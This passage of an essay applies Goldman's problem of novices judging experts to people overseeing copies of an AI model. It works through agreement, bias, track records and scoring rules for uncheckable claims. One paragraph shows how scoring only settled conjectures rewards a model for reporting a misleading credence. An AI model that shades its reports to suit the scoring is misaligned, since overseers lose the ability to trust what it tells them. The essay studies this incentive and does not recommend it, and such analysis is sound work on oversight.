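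| Evidence | How it helps with human experts | What is left with copies |
|---|---|---|
| Their arguments | One expert may answer every objection while the other can't | A win can't show greater expertise, though it may show which side has the better case |
| Agreement by other experts | Independent experts are unlikely to make the same mistake | Very little |
| Credentials and assessments by others | People who know the field have tested them | Tests set by people still count, and one test covers every copy |
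| Interests and biases | The novice can prefer the expert with less reason to mislead | Every copy has the same biases, so there is no better one to choose |
| Track record | Earlier answers turned out to be right | It still counts, for questions of the same kind |

Goldman used probability theory to show why agreement can add no evidence. Suppose the novice starts with even odds on a conjecture, and a model that is right 90 per cent of the time calls it true. The odds become 9 to 1. If a second, independent model of the same quality agrees, they become 81 to 1. But if the second model is a copy that always gives the same answer as the first, the odds stay at 9 to 1.

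Even if the copy sometimes disagrees, its agreement adds nothing if it agrees equally often, say 80 per cent of the time, whether the first model is right or wrong. To be useful, it must agree more often when the first model is right. If it agreed 95 per cent of the time when the first model was right and 60 per cent of the time when the first model was wrong, its agreement would raise the odds that the first model was right to about 14 to 1.

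On interests, Goldman cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. An overseer whose models are all copies can't turn to a more neutral one, but may know from their training which way they are likely to lean, for instance towards what raters believe. The overseer can then give more weight to answers that go the other way.

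Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of all. His example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Most people can't check it today, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day can check it by looking up. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something others don't.

A proof can make a conjecture checkable, but a claim about whether a policy is good may never become checkable. Another philosopher has objected that it takes expertise to apply tests like Goldman's reliably. For example, it takes a number theorist to judge whether the settled conjectures in a model's record are similar enough to Goldbach's.

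### Four ways to treat an uncheckable claim

An overseer could choose neither to reward nor to penalise claims that nobody can check. This removes the penalty for dissent but adds no reward for accuracy, and it may encourage vagueness. If a checkable answer earns 1 when right and loses 1 when wrong, a model that is 40 per cent sure has an expected loss of 0.2 if it answers clearly and no loss if its answer is too vague to check.

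Asking for a credence and scoring it later gives the model a reason to be accurate if it expects somebody to settle the question. The overseer has to wait for that, and scoring only settled conjectures can also reward a misleading report. Suppose a model is 80 per cent confident that a conjecture is true. It thinks people have a 10 per cent chance of finding a proof if the conjecture is true, and a 50 per cent chance of finding a counterexample if it is false. The overall chance is then 8 per cent for a proof and 10 per cent for a counterexample. Under the squared penalty, the model does best to report 8/18, or about 44 per cent, which makes it appear to doubt a conjecture it considers probably true.

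The overseer could instead ask the model for the chances of a proof and of a counterexample by a fixed date, and score every forecast on that date. The model would then do best to report 8 and 10 per cent, but neither figure is the credence the overseer wanted.

An overseer who acts only on checked claims doesn't have to take a model's word, but gives up any benefit from the unchecked ones. If Christiano is right, competitors who act on such claims may get ahead. Doing nothing can also be risky. If a model warned that criminals could break a widely used code but couldn't show how, a bank that waited for proof might act too late.

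An overseer who defers to a model with a good record can use more of what the model knows, but suffers the full harm when the record turns out to be a poor guide. If a wrong answer would do 99 times as much harm as a right answer would do good, deferring is worthwhile only if the model is right more than 99 per cent of the time. A run of 299 correct answers only just supports that figure, and only for similar questions. When many people defer to copies of the same model, they also make the same mistakes.

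Little depends today on whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, so an overseer can record the model's credence and act only if a proof arrives. A plan that might do irreversible harm is much harder to oversee, because scoring the model's prediction afterward would be too late to prevent the harm, and the model's record on smaller plans is weak evidence about this one. Sometimes people can divide such a plan into steps that they can undo, and check the result of each before taking the next. If they can't, and they turn the plan down, they lose whatever good it would have done and may never find out how much that was.
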